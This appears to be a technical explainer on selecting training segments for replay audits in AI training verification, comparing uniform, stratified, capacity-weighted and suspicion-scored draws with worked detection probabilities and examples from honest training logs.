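# Choosing which training segments to replay: uniform, suspicion-weighted and mixed selection

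## The inspector's choice

In training verification, an outside party checks a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The outside party may be a regulator enforcing rules on large training runs, an inspectorate under a treaty, or a customer who paid another firm to do the training. One method is replay, in which the inspector uses the developer's records to re-execute a stretch of the training and compares the outcome with what the developer recorded. Repeating a stretch takes about as much computing as the original did, so an inspector of a large run can repeat only a small part of it and must choose which. Choosing at random ignores any clues in the records, while choosing by oddities in the records fails when a cheating developer has kept them looking ordinary.

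### How replay works

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the computer measures the model's error on a batch of training data (the loss), works out the direction in which the model's weights should move to reduce that error (the gradient) and adjusts them. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that a crash doesn't force them to start again. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state needed to resume training. The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and it usually carries running averages from one step to the next. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), also saves the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place reached in the data. Without these, a replay can diverge from the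 original run even though the saved weights look right.

The inspector chooses which segments to replay, where a segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. The developer's training log holds the checkpoints, the order of the data, the settings, the losses, the gradient norms (the size of each gradient) and any restarts. Before the inspector chooses, the developer commits to this log by handing over hashes of its contents, which are short fingerprints that stop matching if anyone alters the files. The developer therefore can't repair a segment after learning that the inspector has chosen it.

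To replay a segment, the inspector loads its opening checkpoint, runs the declared training code over the declared batches in the declared order, and ends up with a fresh set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare those weights with the logged closing checkpoint by means of a ratio. Write A for the opening checkpoint, B for the logged closing checkpoint and B′ for the inspector's result:

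mismatch = distance(B′, B) ÷ average of distance(A, B′) and distance(A, B)

The distance is Euclidean, taken over all the weights at once. A mismatch of 0.02 means the two end points are separated by 2% of the distance the segment covered. The replay passes if the mismatch is within a tolerance, which allows for small differences in hardware rounding. A false rejection is a replay that fails even though the developer trained the segment as declared.

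A fabricated segment is one whose closing checkpoint did not come from the declared training. The developer may have trained on extra data that the log omits, skipped steps, or spliced two runs together. Replay exposes the fabrication only if the inspector replays that segment. Suppose the developer invents the checkpoint that closes segment 400 and trains honestly from there. Segment 401 then replays perfectly, because its replay starts from the invented checkpoint. Xia and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system, in which a successful audit verifies only the intervals that the auditor checked.

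They also tested the whole procedure. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five, and planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier then drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the log recorded an update of size zero but the replay produced one of about 0.085, and the verifier stopped there. (Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.) By the time it stopped, the verifier had executed 34 steps, including repeats, and had run for about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Checking a few steps of a short run can therefore take a large fraction of the time and computation used to train it.

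### Why only a sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, explains why re-running everything to be certain is unworkable. The first reason is that a full re-run takes as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely checked this way would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers put together.

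A full re-run would also be less conclusive than one might expect, because small rounding differences build up and two honest executions of a long run end with different weights. Replaying by segment limits this divergence, since every replay starts from a logged checkpoint. Developers also do not want to show their data and weights to an inspector, so Shavit suggests doing the replays on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. He means the cluster to handle only small amounts of training, so it could not repeat the whole run.

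Replaying any number of segments catches only logs that fail to reproduce. A cheater might construct a second log, with different data, that really leads to the same final weights, and every segment of it would pass. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by computing the random seed for the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so that changing a single data point scrambles the whole order.

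How much training an inspector can replay depends partly on what developers and states will accept. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead on their training costs far more readily than a 20% overhead, and notes that in arms control the most stringent inspections may make states less likely to comply. Storage matters too, because each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. Halving the segment length halves the compute needed for one replay but doubles the number of checkpoints the developer must keep. Once the segment length is fixed, the replay budget is the number of segments the inspector has the resources to replay.

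### From ownership disputes to rules on large runs

Replay began as a way to settle who had trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a dispute in which two parties claim a model that has been leaked or stolen. The real trainer can produce the intermediate checkpoints and the order of the data. The thief has the final weights, and perhaps the dataset and settings, but not the random choices that shaped the run, so the thief has to invent a history. The paper's goal was to make any such forgery take at least as much work as honest training. It also suggested that a model owner who distributes training across many untrusted machines could check that each had done its share.

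Their work already includes both ways of selecting segments. They remark that a verifier who picks enough pairs of checkpoints at random can be confident in the result, but the procedure they specify replays the segments with the largest weight changes.

Shavit applied the idea to governments checking developers, or each other. In his scheme, AI chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments, and an inspectorate tracks who owns the chips so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. For each snapshot, the developer must supply a "training transcript" containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of the run that produced it. The inspector must then verify that the transcript is genuine, mainly by replaying segments of the training run.

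The cheater here is much stronger than the thief of 2021, because a developer hiding a forbidden run has carried it out and knows every detail of it. Money is also less of an obstacle, since a state might gladly pay twice the cost of the run to keep the violation hidden. Making forgery as expensive as honest training would have stopped the thief but might not deter this developer. Shavit therefore defines a good protocol by two quantities. It is J-efficient if the inspector's checks take at most J units of computing time, and F-hard if forging a substantially different transcript that reliably passes takes at least F units. He wants F as high as possible and leaves the search for a provably secure protocol to later work.

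Two features of the setting help the inspector. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", one who breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, so a good chance of detection may deter cheating even when detection isn't certain. The developer must also commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. Inspectors can build up a stock of secret tests, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. It is unclear how long a rule for selecting segments would stay secret over years of inspections.

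### What recent proposals specify

Most of the 2025 and 2026 proposals considered here name a selection rule, usually a random draw. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest re-executing the training between randomly sampled pairs of adjacent checkpoints. They note that when a developer splices two runs together, the only false segment is the one at the join, so a random sample will probably miss it. To address this, they propose running tests that take little compute on every segment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also list re-running parts of declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust, but their executive summary gives no rule for choosing the parts.

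The more technical protocols have to specify exactly how segments are chosen, because software will carry them out. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of deep-learning training, the verifier draws a fixed number of segments uniformly at random. *OVIG* (2026) sets a fraction of the intervals to audit, and a committee replays the sampled intervals and votes. In the blockchain scheme *SEDULity* (2025), each committee member picks some training stages at random, and if one member finds a dishonest stage, the others verify it too.

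Xia and colleagues depart from the pattern. Their auditor ranks logged steps by how unusual their loss change and weight update size are. It uses part of its budget for random draws from the top of the ranking and the rest for random draws from all steps not yet selected. Choi and colleagues had sketched a similar approach three years earlier, which was to retrain every segment that looks suspicious on a series of checks that take little compute, plus some random ones. Xia and colleagues also compared their rule with uniform sampling. It did better against one kind of cheating and worse against another, so the choice of rule matters.

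### Policies, cheaters and a worked example

Selection policies differ in the inclusion probability they assign to each segment, which is the chance that the segment is replayed. Uniform selection assigns every segment the same probability.

Suspicion-weighted selection gives each segment a suspicion score, computed from the log, that measures how unusual the segment looks. A large weight change, a loss spike, a restart or an odd gradient norm would raise the score. Segments with higher scores have a higher inclusion probability, and those that score above a set threshold are called flagged segments. In the deterministic form, top-Q selection, the inspector replays the Q highest-scoring segments of each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Anyone who has the log and knows the rule can work out in advance which segments the inspector will replay.

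A mixed policy divides the replay budget between uniform and suspicion-weighted selection. The uniform part guarantees every segment a minimum inclusion probability, called the uniform floor, whatever its score. If 10 replays are drawn uniformly from 1,000 segments, the floor is 1%.

How well any of these works depends on who is cheating. A crude cheater fabricates without regard to how the segments look in the log. Choi and colleagues simulated such a case by splicing two training runs of GPT-2, a small language model, and the weight change at the join stood out at once. An adaptive cheater knows or guesses the selection rule and fabricates so as to avoid selection. In the splicing case, that could mean inserting invented checkpoints between the two runs so that one big jump becomes several small ones. (Choi and colleagues found that a different test, on what the model has memorised, still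 gives this trick away; a cheater who knew of that test would have to work around it as well.)

One example will serve to compare the policies. A declared run has 1,000 segments of equal length, and the inspector has a budget of 50 replays, so the audit repeats 5% of the training. The suspicion score flags 100 segments. Ten segments are fabricated, and the two cheaters differ only in where they have put them:

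| | Among the 100 flagged | Among the 900 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Crude cheater: fabricated segments | 8 | 2 |
| Crude cheater: honest segments | 92 | 898 |
| Adaptive cheater: fabricated segments | 0 | 10 |
| Adaptive cheater: honest segments | 100 | 890 |

The figures are illustrative. Even with the crude cheater, 92 of the 100 flagged segments are innocent, because honest runs also have spikes and restarts. We assume for now that the inspector always recognises a fabrication when replaying it, so one fabricated segment among the 50 is enough to expose the developer.

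We compare policies on this run by their lift, which is the average inclusion probability of the fabricated segments divided by that of all segments. Every policy replays 50 different segments out of 1,000, so the average over all segments is always 5%, and a policy can raise the chances of some segments only by lowering those of others. Uniform selection has a lift of 1 against both cheaters. A policy that gave the fabricated segments an average inclusion probability of 10% would have a lift of 2, and one that never replayed them would have a lift of 0. The inspector sees the 100 flags but must choose a policy without knowing which cheater, if either, they face.

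## Drawing a uniform sample and what it guarantees

An inspector who doesn't know what kind of cheater they face can ignore the flags and draw 50 segments at random. The draw takes almost no computing, but the inspector must make sure that the developer can't predict the result and neither side can influence it. Election officials have the same problem when they check machine counts by hand-counting the paper ballots from a random sample of precincts, and their methods also work for training segments.

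### Making the draw

The developer has already committed to the log, so it can no longer change the checkpoints. The two sides next agree on a numbering of the segments, such as 000 to 999 in order of training. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, insist on both steps for election audits. Without an agreed numbering, the parties could dispute which unit a drawn number meant.

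The sample then depends on a random number called the seed. To audit a general election in Pennsylvania, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice and entered the result into software that picked batches of ballots, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*. Calandrino and colleagues are wary of picking units by dice alone, because onlookers can't rule out a swapped or sticky die. They imagine a cheater who rigs one die so it never shows a digit below five. If officials rolled three dice for each segment number and one was rigged this way, they could never draw the 125 segments whose digits are all below five. A developer who knew this could safely fabricate those segments.

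In the procedure Calandrino and colleagues propose, each participant rolls dice in private, writes down fifty digits and seals the sheet in an envelope. Officials open the envelopes once the results are final, and a computer combines the digits into one seed. A cryptographically secure generator expands the seed into a long list of numbers that nobody could predict without the seed. One honest participant is enough to make the outcome unpredictable, whatever the others wrote. The officials publish the digits, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the sample.

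In a training audit, the inspector and the developer could each contribute a number in a sealed envelope to seed a random number generator. If they exchanged hashes instead of envelopes, whoever revealed their number last could work out the sample beforehand and refuse to continue, so the rules would have to penalise refusal. *OVIG* avoids this exchange by computing the seed from the posted commitments and a public random value that appears only afterwards. Either way, the inspector draws without replacement, reading segment numbers off the generator's list and skipping repeats until there are 50 different segments.

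### What 50 replays find

The sample leaves 950 of the 1,000 segments unreplayed. The chance that the first of the ten fabricated segments is among them is 950/1000. If it is, 949 unreplayed places remain among the other 999 segments, so the second escapes with probability 949/999, and so on down to the tenth:

chance of missing all ten = 950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 = 0.597

The inspector therefore finds at least one fabrication with probability 40.3%. This probability does not depend on where the ten segments lie or how they look in the log, so it is the same for the crude cheater and the adaptive cheater.

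The chance of detection depends heavily on how many segments the developer has fabricated. With 57 fabrications, 50 replays would expose the developer 95% of the time. With one, the chance is 5%, so uniform selection does badly against a splice that leaves a single false segment at the join. To find at least one of ten fabrications with 95% probability, the inspector would have to replay 258 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

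The length of the run matters much less if the cheater has to fabricate a fixed share of it. If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments are fabricated, or 1%, then 50 uniformly chosen replays find at least one with probability 39.6%, even though they repeat only 0.5% of the training. But if the cheater needs to fabricate only one segment, 50 replays find it with probability 0.5%, compared with 5% in a run of 1,000 segments.

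### Stratified and fixed-interval draws

A simple random draw can leave long stretches of training unchecked. If we divide the example run into 50 blocks of 20 consecutive segments, a simple random draw misses about 18 of them on average. An inspector who wants every part of the run represented can use a stratified draw, picking one segment at random from each block. A fixed-interval draw also spreads out the replays. The inspector picks one of the first 20 segments at random, then replays it and every 20th segment after it.

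Each method gives every segment an inclusion probability of 5%, so each has a lift of 1 against any cheater. They still differ in how often they find at least one of ten fabrications:

| Draw | Positions best for the cheater | Positions worst for the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Stratified, one from each block of 20 | 40.1% | 50% |
| Every 20th segment, random start | 5% | 50% |
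| Every 20th segment, known start | 0% | 100% |

Against the stratified draw, the cheater does best by putting the ten fabrications in ten different blocks, which lowers the chance of detection by only about 0.1 percentage points compared with an unstratified draw. Putting them all in one block raises that chance to 50%. Stratification also keeps the choice within each block unpredictable.

The fixed-interval draw is much weaker, because there are only 20 possible samples. If a developer fabricates segments 7, 27, 47 and so on up to 187, all ten fall in the same sample, and the inspector finds them only by starting at 7. The developer can plan this without knowing the starting point, because the interval determines which segments are replayed together. A developer who also knows the starting point can fabricate only segments that won't be replayed.

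An inspector could also toss a weighted coin for each segment and replay it with probability 5%. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, describes a public version that uses four ten-sided dice per precinct, a printed table of probabilities and a video of the rolling. If ten segments are fabricated, the 5% coin toss has a 40.1% chance of selecting at least one of them. The number of replays varies, typically by about seven either side of 50, so an inspector with a fixed budget would prefer to draw exactly 50.

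### Why no policy has a better worst case

Suppose a developer who knows the selection policy fabricates the segment least likely to be replayed. The selection probabilities of all N segments add up to the replay budget, n, so their average is n/N, and the lowest can't be above that average. With 50 replays and 1,000 segments, no policy can guarantee more than a 5% chance of replaying the fabricated segment, and uniform selection guarantees exactly 5%.

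For several fabrications, inclusion probabilities are not enough to settle the matter, as the fixed-interval draw shows. The proof has to consider whole samples:

1. Take any policy for choosing 50 segments, and let d be its chance of finding at least one of ten fabrications when they lie in the positions that suit the cheater best.
2. Now let the inspector shuffle the segment numbers at random before applying the policy, without telling the developer how.
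3. Under any particular shuffle, the ten fabrications land on some set of ten positions in the original policy. The chance of detection there is at least d, because d was the lowest value for any set of positions. The average over all shuffles is therefore at least d as well.
4. After a random shuffle, every set of 50 segments is equally likely to be the sample. The shuffled policy is thus the simple random draw, whose chance of detection is 40.3%. So d can't exceed 40.3%.

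For example, the fixed-interval draw's chance of detection ranges from 5% to 50% depending on where the fabrications lie, and averages 40.3% over all possible placements. Every other policy that replays 50 different segments has the same average, so one that does better than 40.3% against some placements must do worse against others.

The cheater has a matching guarantee. A developer who places ten fabrications at random, and leaves no sign of them in the log, limits every selection policy to a 40.3% chance of catching one, because any 50 segments the inspector picks will include at least one fabrication with that probability. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* (Rivest, 2007), an earlier paper with the same title as the joint one, connects election audits with inspection games, a standard model in game theory in which inspector and inspected both do best by choosing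 at random. In such a game, the inspector can guarantee at least a 40.3% chance of detection, and the developer can guarantee that it is no higher.

Choosing the segments one at a time doesn't help the inspector. Until a replay fails, every result has been a pass, so the inspector could have planned the same sequence in advance. Varying the sample size around an average of 50 doesn't help either, because each additional replay adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

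The proof assumes that all segments are equally useful to the cheater and take the same amount of compute to replay. The assumption most open to dispute is that the cheater can fabricate any segment without leaving signs in the log. If every fabrication left a loss spike, no fabricated segment would look ordinary, and shuffling the numbers would discard information the inspector could use. The adaptive cheater in the example satisfies this assumption, but the crude cheater doesn't, because eight of its ten fabricated segments are flagged. Other policies can beat 40.3% against the crude cheater.

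### When some segments could hide more than others

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 segments are five times as long as the rest, and that the cheater needs to hide as much undeclared training as ten short segments could hold. The cheater can then use two long segments instead of ten short ones. If 50 segments are chosen uniformly at random for replay, the chance of including at least one of the cheater's segments is only 9.8% with two long segments, compared with 40.3% with ten short ones.

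Rivest pointed out that precinct audits have this weakness. If officials choose precincts uniformly, a cheater does best to corrupt a few of the largest. Aslam, Popa and Rivest measured the effect on data from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, with 640 precincts of between 132 and 1,637 votes. They assumed a winning margin of 1% and a cheater who switches at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. If all the precincts were the same size, the cheater would have to corrupt 16 of them to change the result, and recounting 93 would catch at least one with 92% probability. With the real sizes, corrupting seven large precincts is enough, and recounting 93 uniformly drawn precincts catches at least one with only 67% probability. Officials would have to recount 193 uniformly drawn precincts to get back to 92%.

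Giving larger units a higher inclusion probability is more efficient. Rivest shows by an exchange argument that, for a given expected number of audited units, a unit that could hide more should never have a lower probability than one that could hide less. If it did, the inspector could swap the two probabilities without adding any replays, and the cheater would gain nothing because the unit now less likely to be checked is the one that could hide less.

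Aslam and colleagues derive exact weights. Let h be the most that a given segment could hide, H the total that the cheater needs to hide, and r the risk of missing the fraud that the inspector is willing to accept. The aim is for the chance of escape to depend only on how much the cheater hides in total, so that spreading it over more segments or fewer makes no difference. This holds if each segment goes unreplayed, independently of the others, with probability

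r^(h/H)

When we multiply these probabilities over the segments the cheater chose, the exponents add. Together the segments must be able to hide at least H, so the exponents sum to at least 1 and the chance of escape is at most r. The inclusion probability of each segment is therefore 1 − r^(h/H). For the original example of equal segments, with ten fabrications and an accepted risk of 5%, the formula gives 25.9% for every segment, or about 259 replays, close to the 258 found earlier. In Ohio it gives the largest precinct a 40.8% chance of a recount and the smallest 4.1%. To get the full 92% guarantee, officials would recount 92.6 precincts on average, less than half as many as uniform selection needs.

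Under this rule the number of replays varies. An inspector with a fixed budget can use another of their methods, which is to make a set number of draws, picking each segment with probability proportional to its h, and ignore repeats. If T is the sum of h over all segments, t draws detect the fraud with probability at least 1 − (1 − H/T)^t. In the example with long segments, T is 1,200 and H is 10, so 50 draws guarantee a detection probability of at least 34.2%.

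Comparing the weighted draw with the uniform draw's 9.8% overstates the benefit of weighting, because the weighted draw picks more long segments, which take more computing to replay. On average it uses as much computing as replaying 86 short segments, while the uniform draw uses as much as replaying 60. With the same computing as the weighted draw, a uniform draw could cover about 72 segments, which would raise its chance of finding one of the two long fabrications to 13.9%. That is still less than half the weighted draw's chance. If the inspector can set the rules before training starts, a simpler remedy is to require checkpoints at equal intervals so that all segments are the same length.

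The inspector can compute these weights from the declared training plan, for instance from the number of steps in each segment, before seeing any losses or gradient norms, so a cheater can't change them by smoothing the log. The guarantee holds even if the developer knows every probability, but it depends on h being a true upper limit. If the cheater in the Ohio example switched more than 20% of a precinct's votes, they could change the election result with fewer precincts, and the guarantee would fail.

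Aslam and colleagues also consider weights based on reported votes, which a cheater does influence. These weights are still safe when the reported votes limit how much fraud is possible. For example, a precinct that reports almost no votes for the winner can't have given the winner many false ones. To base weights on the training log in the same way, an inspector would need to show that a segment's log entries limit how much cheating it could hide. A smooth loss curve may make cheating seem less likely, but it doesn't limit how much the segment could hide.

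Rivest adds a correction for very large units. If a segment's capacity h exceeds H, the total the cheater needs to hide, the excess is irrelevant, so the inspector should reduce h to H. When every segment could hide H on its own, all the weights become equal and the rule returns to uniform selection. This applies to a developer who needs only one false segment to join two runs, provided any segment could serve as the join.

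### The case for random selection in recent schemes

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a blockchain in which participants earn rewards by training models. The trainer posts hashes of the checkpoints, and a verifier then draws training stages uniformly without replacement and retrains them. The verifier generates the draw from a secret unrelated to the public seed that fixes the data order, so the trainer can't predict which stages will be drawn.

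A secret draw that favoured some stages could be just as hard to predict as a uniform one, so unpredictability alone doesn't require equal probabilities. Zhao and colleagues have a separate objection to looking for suspicious stages, which is that once a verifier fixes the criteria for suspicion, cheaters can design attacks that avoid them. They relate this to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their objection is to the rule Jia and colleagues adopted, which replays the largest weight changes. The argument is strongest against deterministic rules such as top-Q selection, and it doesn't rule out using some of the replays on suspicious stages. Zhao and colleagues' own stages all take the same amount of computing, so the chance of detection depends only on how many the trainer has faked, as in the worst-case proof.

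Zhao and colleagues aim for "incentive security", which means that a trainer who wants to make money does best by training honestly, even if some cheating would go undetected. In their experimental setting, the reward is twice the cost of training. A trainer who fakes ten of 1,000 stages saves 1% of that cost. If the verifier checks 50 stages and recognises every fake, the trainer has a 40.3% chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of about 81% of the training cost. A modest chance of detection is therefore enough to make such cheating unprofitable. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, and it doesn't need to grow at all if cheaters also pay a penalty.

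They tested the scheme on two small image-recognition tasks with 1,000 stages each, and in the largest audits each verifier checked 50, the same numbers as in the worked example. They report that this detected almost all partial cheating. However, the timings they give go up in steps of 10% of the run, or 100 stages. Calculation alone shows that if 100 stages are faked and replaying a faked stage always exposes it, 50 replays would miss all of them less than 0.5% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the scheme catches a cheater who fakes only ten stages.

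Checking an honest run took 171 seconds, or 6.1% of the 2,782 seconds spent on training. This is slightly more than the 5% of stages checked because a fifth of the stages were decoys, which the trainer runs with a different random seed and the verifier has to retrain twice to identify. Verifiers earn a reward for each decoy they find. Without decoys, if cheating were rare, a verifier could profit more by reporting success without checking anything.

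The financial argument only partly applies to governments inspecting developers, because a developer hiding a forbidden run isn't trying to save money. A 40.3% chance of being caught deters such a developer only if the consequences are severe enough.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes random selection at a much finer scale. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its data or weights. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results. An auditor later picks a training step and a calculation within it, then selects entries of the result at random, and the developer has to prove that those entries are correct. The auditor reveals the seed only after the hashes are final. In an opening test, the auditor also picks random items from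 the committed dataset, and the developer must run one training step on them. The developer can't prepare that step in advance because the auditor picks the items after the commitment.

With 4,605 random entries, they calculate that the chance of missing a deviation that affects at least 1% of the entries is 1 in 10^20. The reasoning is the same as for the ten fabricated segments, which also make up 1% of the whole. The guarantee is much stronger here because the auditor checks thousands of entries, each a small calculation, while the inspector can replay only 50 segments. However, it covers only the calculation the auditor has chosen, not steps that nobody challenges.

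Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't require the auditor to choose steps uniformly, and they let the auditor consider hashes published earlier. Those hashes wouldn't help an auditor look for unusual steps, since they reveal nothing about the values behind them. The system is still a design, and they estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years. They note that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a model with even a million weights.

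## Scoring segments for suspicion

To do better than uniform selection against a crude cheater, the inspector needs a suspicion score. Large weight changes, loss spikes, restarts and odd gradient norms also occur in honest training, so a useful score has to measure how unusual a segment is for that point in the run.

### What each signal can reveal

The weight change is the Euclidean distance between a segment's opening and closing checkpoints. A splice usually makes it large, since the weights of two separately trained models tend to be far apart. Undeclared data can also increase it. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text than declared to one segment of a GPT-2 run, and in another test they added 5% computer code. Both times the weight change at that segment rose above its neighbours'. A cheater can suppress the rise by leaving out as much declared data as they add. An unusually small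 change is also suspicious, because a forger who skips the training and saves the same weights twice produces a change of zero.

Honest developers sometimes change the weights abruptly too. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six open language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. After the largest model's main training, the team averaged four checkpoints from the last 4,500 steps and continued from the average. No training step produces that average, so it looks like a splice in the log, but an inspector can confirm it by recomputing the average.

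A loss spike is a sudden and usually brief rise in the loss. A splice can cause a spike if the second model fits the declared data worse than the first, or a drop if it fits better. Spikes also have many innocent causes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, traces two early spikes to stretches of data in which a single token (a word or part of a word) filled the whole context. Duplicated documents also caused 16 small, brief drops in the loss in each phase of training, because they appeared at about the same place in each of 16 data files. *BioMatrix* (2026), on a model trained on text and biological data, attributes its spikes to occasional batches with large gradients. The loss recovered within a few steps each time, and checkpoints from before and after the spikes did about equally well on held-out data.

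A permanent jump in the loss is weak evidence of a splice, because honest runs can have one too. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes honest runs in which the loss jumped and stayed high. The developers prevented these jumps by changing the model's architecture and one optimizer setting.

A restart is a point where training stopped and resumed from a saved checkpoint. A cheater could use the pause to substitute a checkpoint trained elsewhere, or label undeclared training as a failed branch that they later discarded. But hardware fails often enough in large runs that the K2 team treats automatic restarts as routine. The team also went back to earlier checkpoints on purpose to escape loss spikes. Every 30 minutes, a program read the recent losses of the largest model. It rolled the run back if ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and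 at least one exceeded 1.2. An inspector who knows such a rule can work out when it should have triggered, and give a higher score to restarts that neither the rule nor a hardware fault explains. (Engineers also roll runs back by hand, so an unexplained restart isn't proof of anything.)

The gradient norm can change when someone tampers with the gradients or trains on unusual data, but it partly overlaps with the other signals. The K2 team tested whether high norms give warning of loss spikes and found that only norms in the last ten steps before a spike helped predict it. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, and the team suspects that the rise is already part of the spike. An inspector who added a loss score to a gradient score would often count the same event twice.

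### Correcting for what is normal

Scoring segments by raw values, such as the size of the weight changes, would lead the inspector to the wrong segments. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves the update almost unchanged. The step size depends mostly on the learning rate, a setting that developers raise and lower during the run. The largest raw weight changes will therefore tend to come from the period with the highest learning rate, whether or not anyone cheated. At the other extreme, *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, found that the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015.

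Training loss changes with the data mixture. The largest K2-Horizon model had an average loss of 0.88 at the end of its first training phase and 1.10 at the start of the second, which used a different mixture. The average was still 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of the second phase, so an inspector who flagged every loss above 0.97 would have flagged ordinary steps throughout that phase.

The inspector must know whether the developer recorded gradient norms before or after clipping. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, commonly 1. If the log holds clipped values, norms of 1.1 and 100 both appear as 1. The K2 team recorded unclipped values, and clipping affected only 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Norms also drift during a run. In K2-V2 they rose until the middle and then fell, whereas its developers say norms usually increase towards the end.

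Both K2 reports correct for drift in the loss by comparing each value with its recent past:

score = (value − local median) ÷ (1.4826 × local spread)

The local spread is the median distance of recent values from the local median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because one extreme neighbour hardly changes them. The K2 teams used the preceding 1% of the run as the window. They counted a spike when the score passed 5 and ended it once the score had stayed below 2 for three steps. To score a whole segment, an inspector can take the highest score of any step in it. The inspector should ignore whether scores are positive or negative, since both sudden rises and sudden falls can indicate a splice. The window should also restart wherever the developer declares a change of data, or else every step after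 the change will look like a spike.

The weight change needs one more correction, which is to divide it by the sum of the learning rates over the segment. Suppose that each segment in the worked example has 100 steps, and compare two of them:

| | Segment 20 | Segment 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00012 |
| Sum over 100 steps | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Weight change | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight change ÷ sum | 200 | 250 |

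On raw weight change, segment 640 looks unremarkable, since it moved half as far as segment 20. Its ten nearest neighbours, however, have corrected values of 196, 198, 199, 201, 202, 204, 205, 207, 208 and 210. Their median is 203, and their median distance from it is 4. The score is therefore

(250 − 203) ÷ (1.4826 × 4) = 7.9

With a threshold of 5, the inspector flags segment 640. A simple rule can combine the signals: give any unexplained restart a score just above the threshold, then use the segment's highest score. Using the highest score avoids counting a loss spike and the large gradient that accompanies it as separate evidence.

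The score of 7.9 can't be read as a probability, because losses don't follow a bell curve. If they did, a score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million steps, but the largest K2-Horizon model had 154 such spikes in the 450,000 steps of its final run. Half of those in the first phase peaked above a score of about 17, and the highest reached about 950. The threshold of 5 is a convention, and we can learn how many innocent segments it flags only from the record of honest runs.

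### How often honest runs look suspicious

K2-Horizon provides an unusually full record, because the team applied the same spike rule to all six models and counted training that it later discarded:

| Model, by billions of weights | Steps | Spikes in final run | Spikes in discarded training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
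| 32 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

A rollback here means a restart that went back more than 250 steps, the usual gap between checkpoints. With each final run divided into 1,000 equal segments, spikes begin in at most 30 segments for the 36-billion-parameter model and at most 403 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 100 flags in the worked example are well between those two limits, even before counting the other signals.

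The models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights saw identical batches of data at every step, yet one had more than seven times as many spikes as the other. An inspector therefore can't predict a run's normal spike rate from its dataset. A developer's earlier runs may not predict it well either. In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes did. The team suspects the constant learning rate is the reason, since the smallest model, whose learning rate declined, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%.

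Some developers report far fewer loss spikes. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one brief spike while training a 196-billion-weight model on 17.2 trillion tokens. Such claims are hard to compare unless developers count spikes in the same way. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run lasted four steps or fewer, and a smoothed loss curve could easily hide them. Published curves may also leave out discarded training, where 59% of that model's spikes occurred. An inspector also needs the discarded branches, partly to see what prompted each rollback.

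Restarts can be even more concentrated. During one difficult stretch, the largest K2-Horizon run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. A later stage of training, with longer documents and mostly lower learning rates, went much more smoothly but still had 30 restarts from the latest checkpoint and three rollbacks in 57,000 steps. Counting every restart would give one difficult segment a very high score, so it makes more sense to score only the unexplained restarts.

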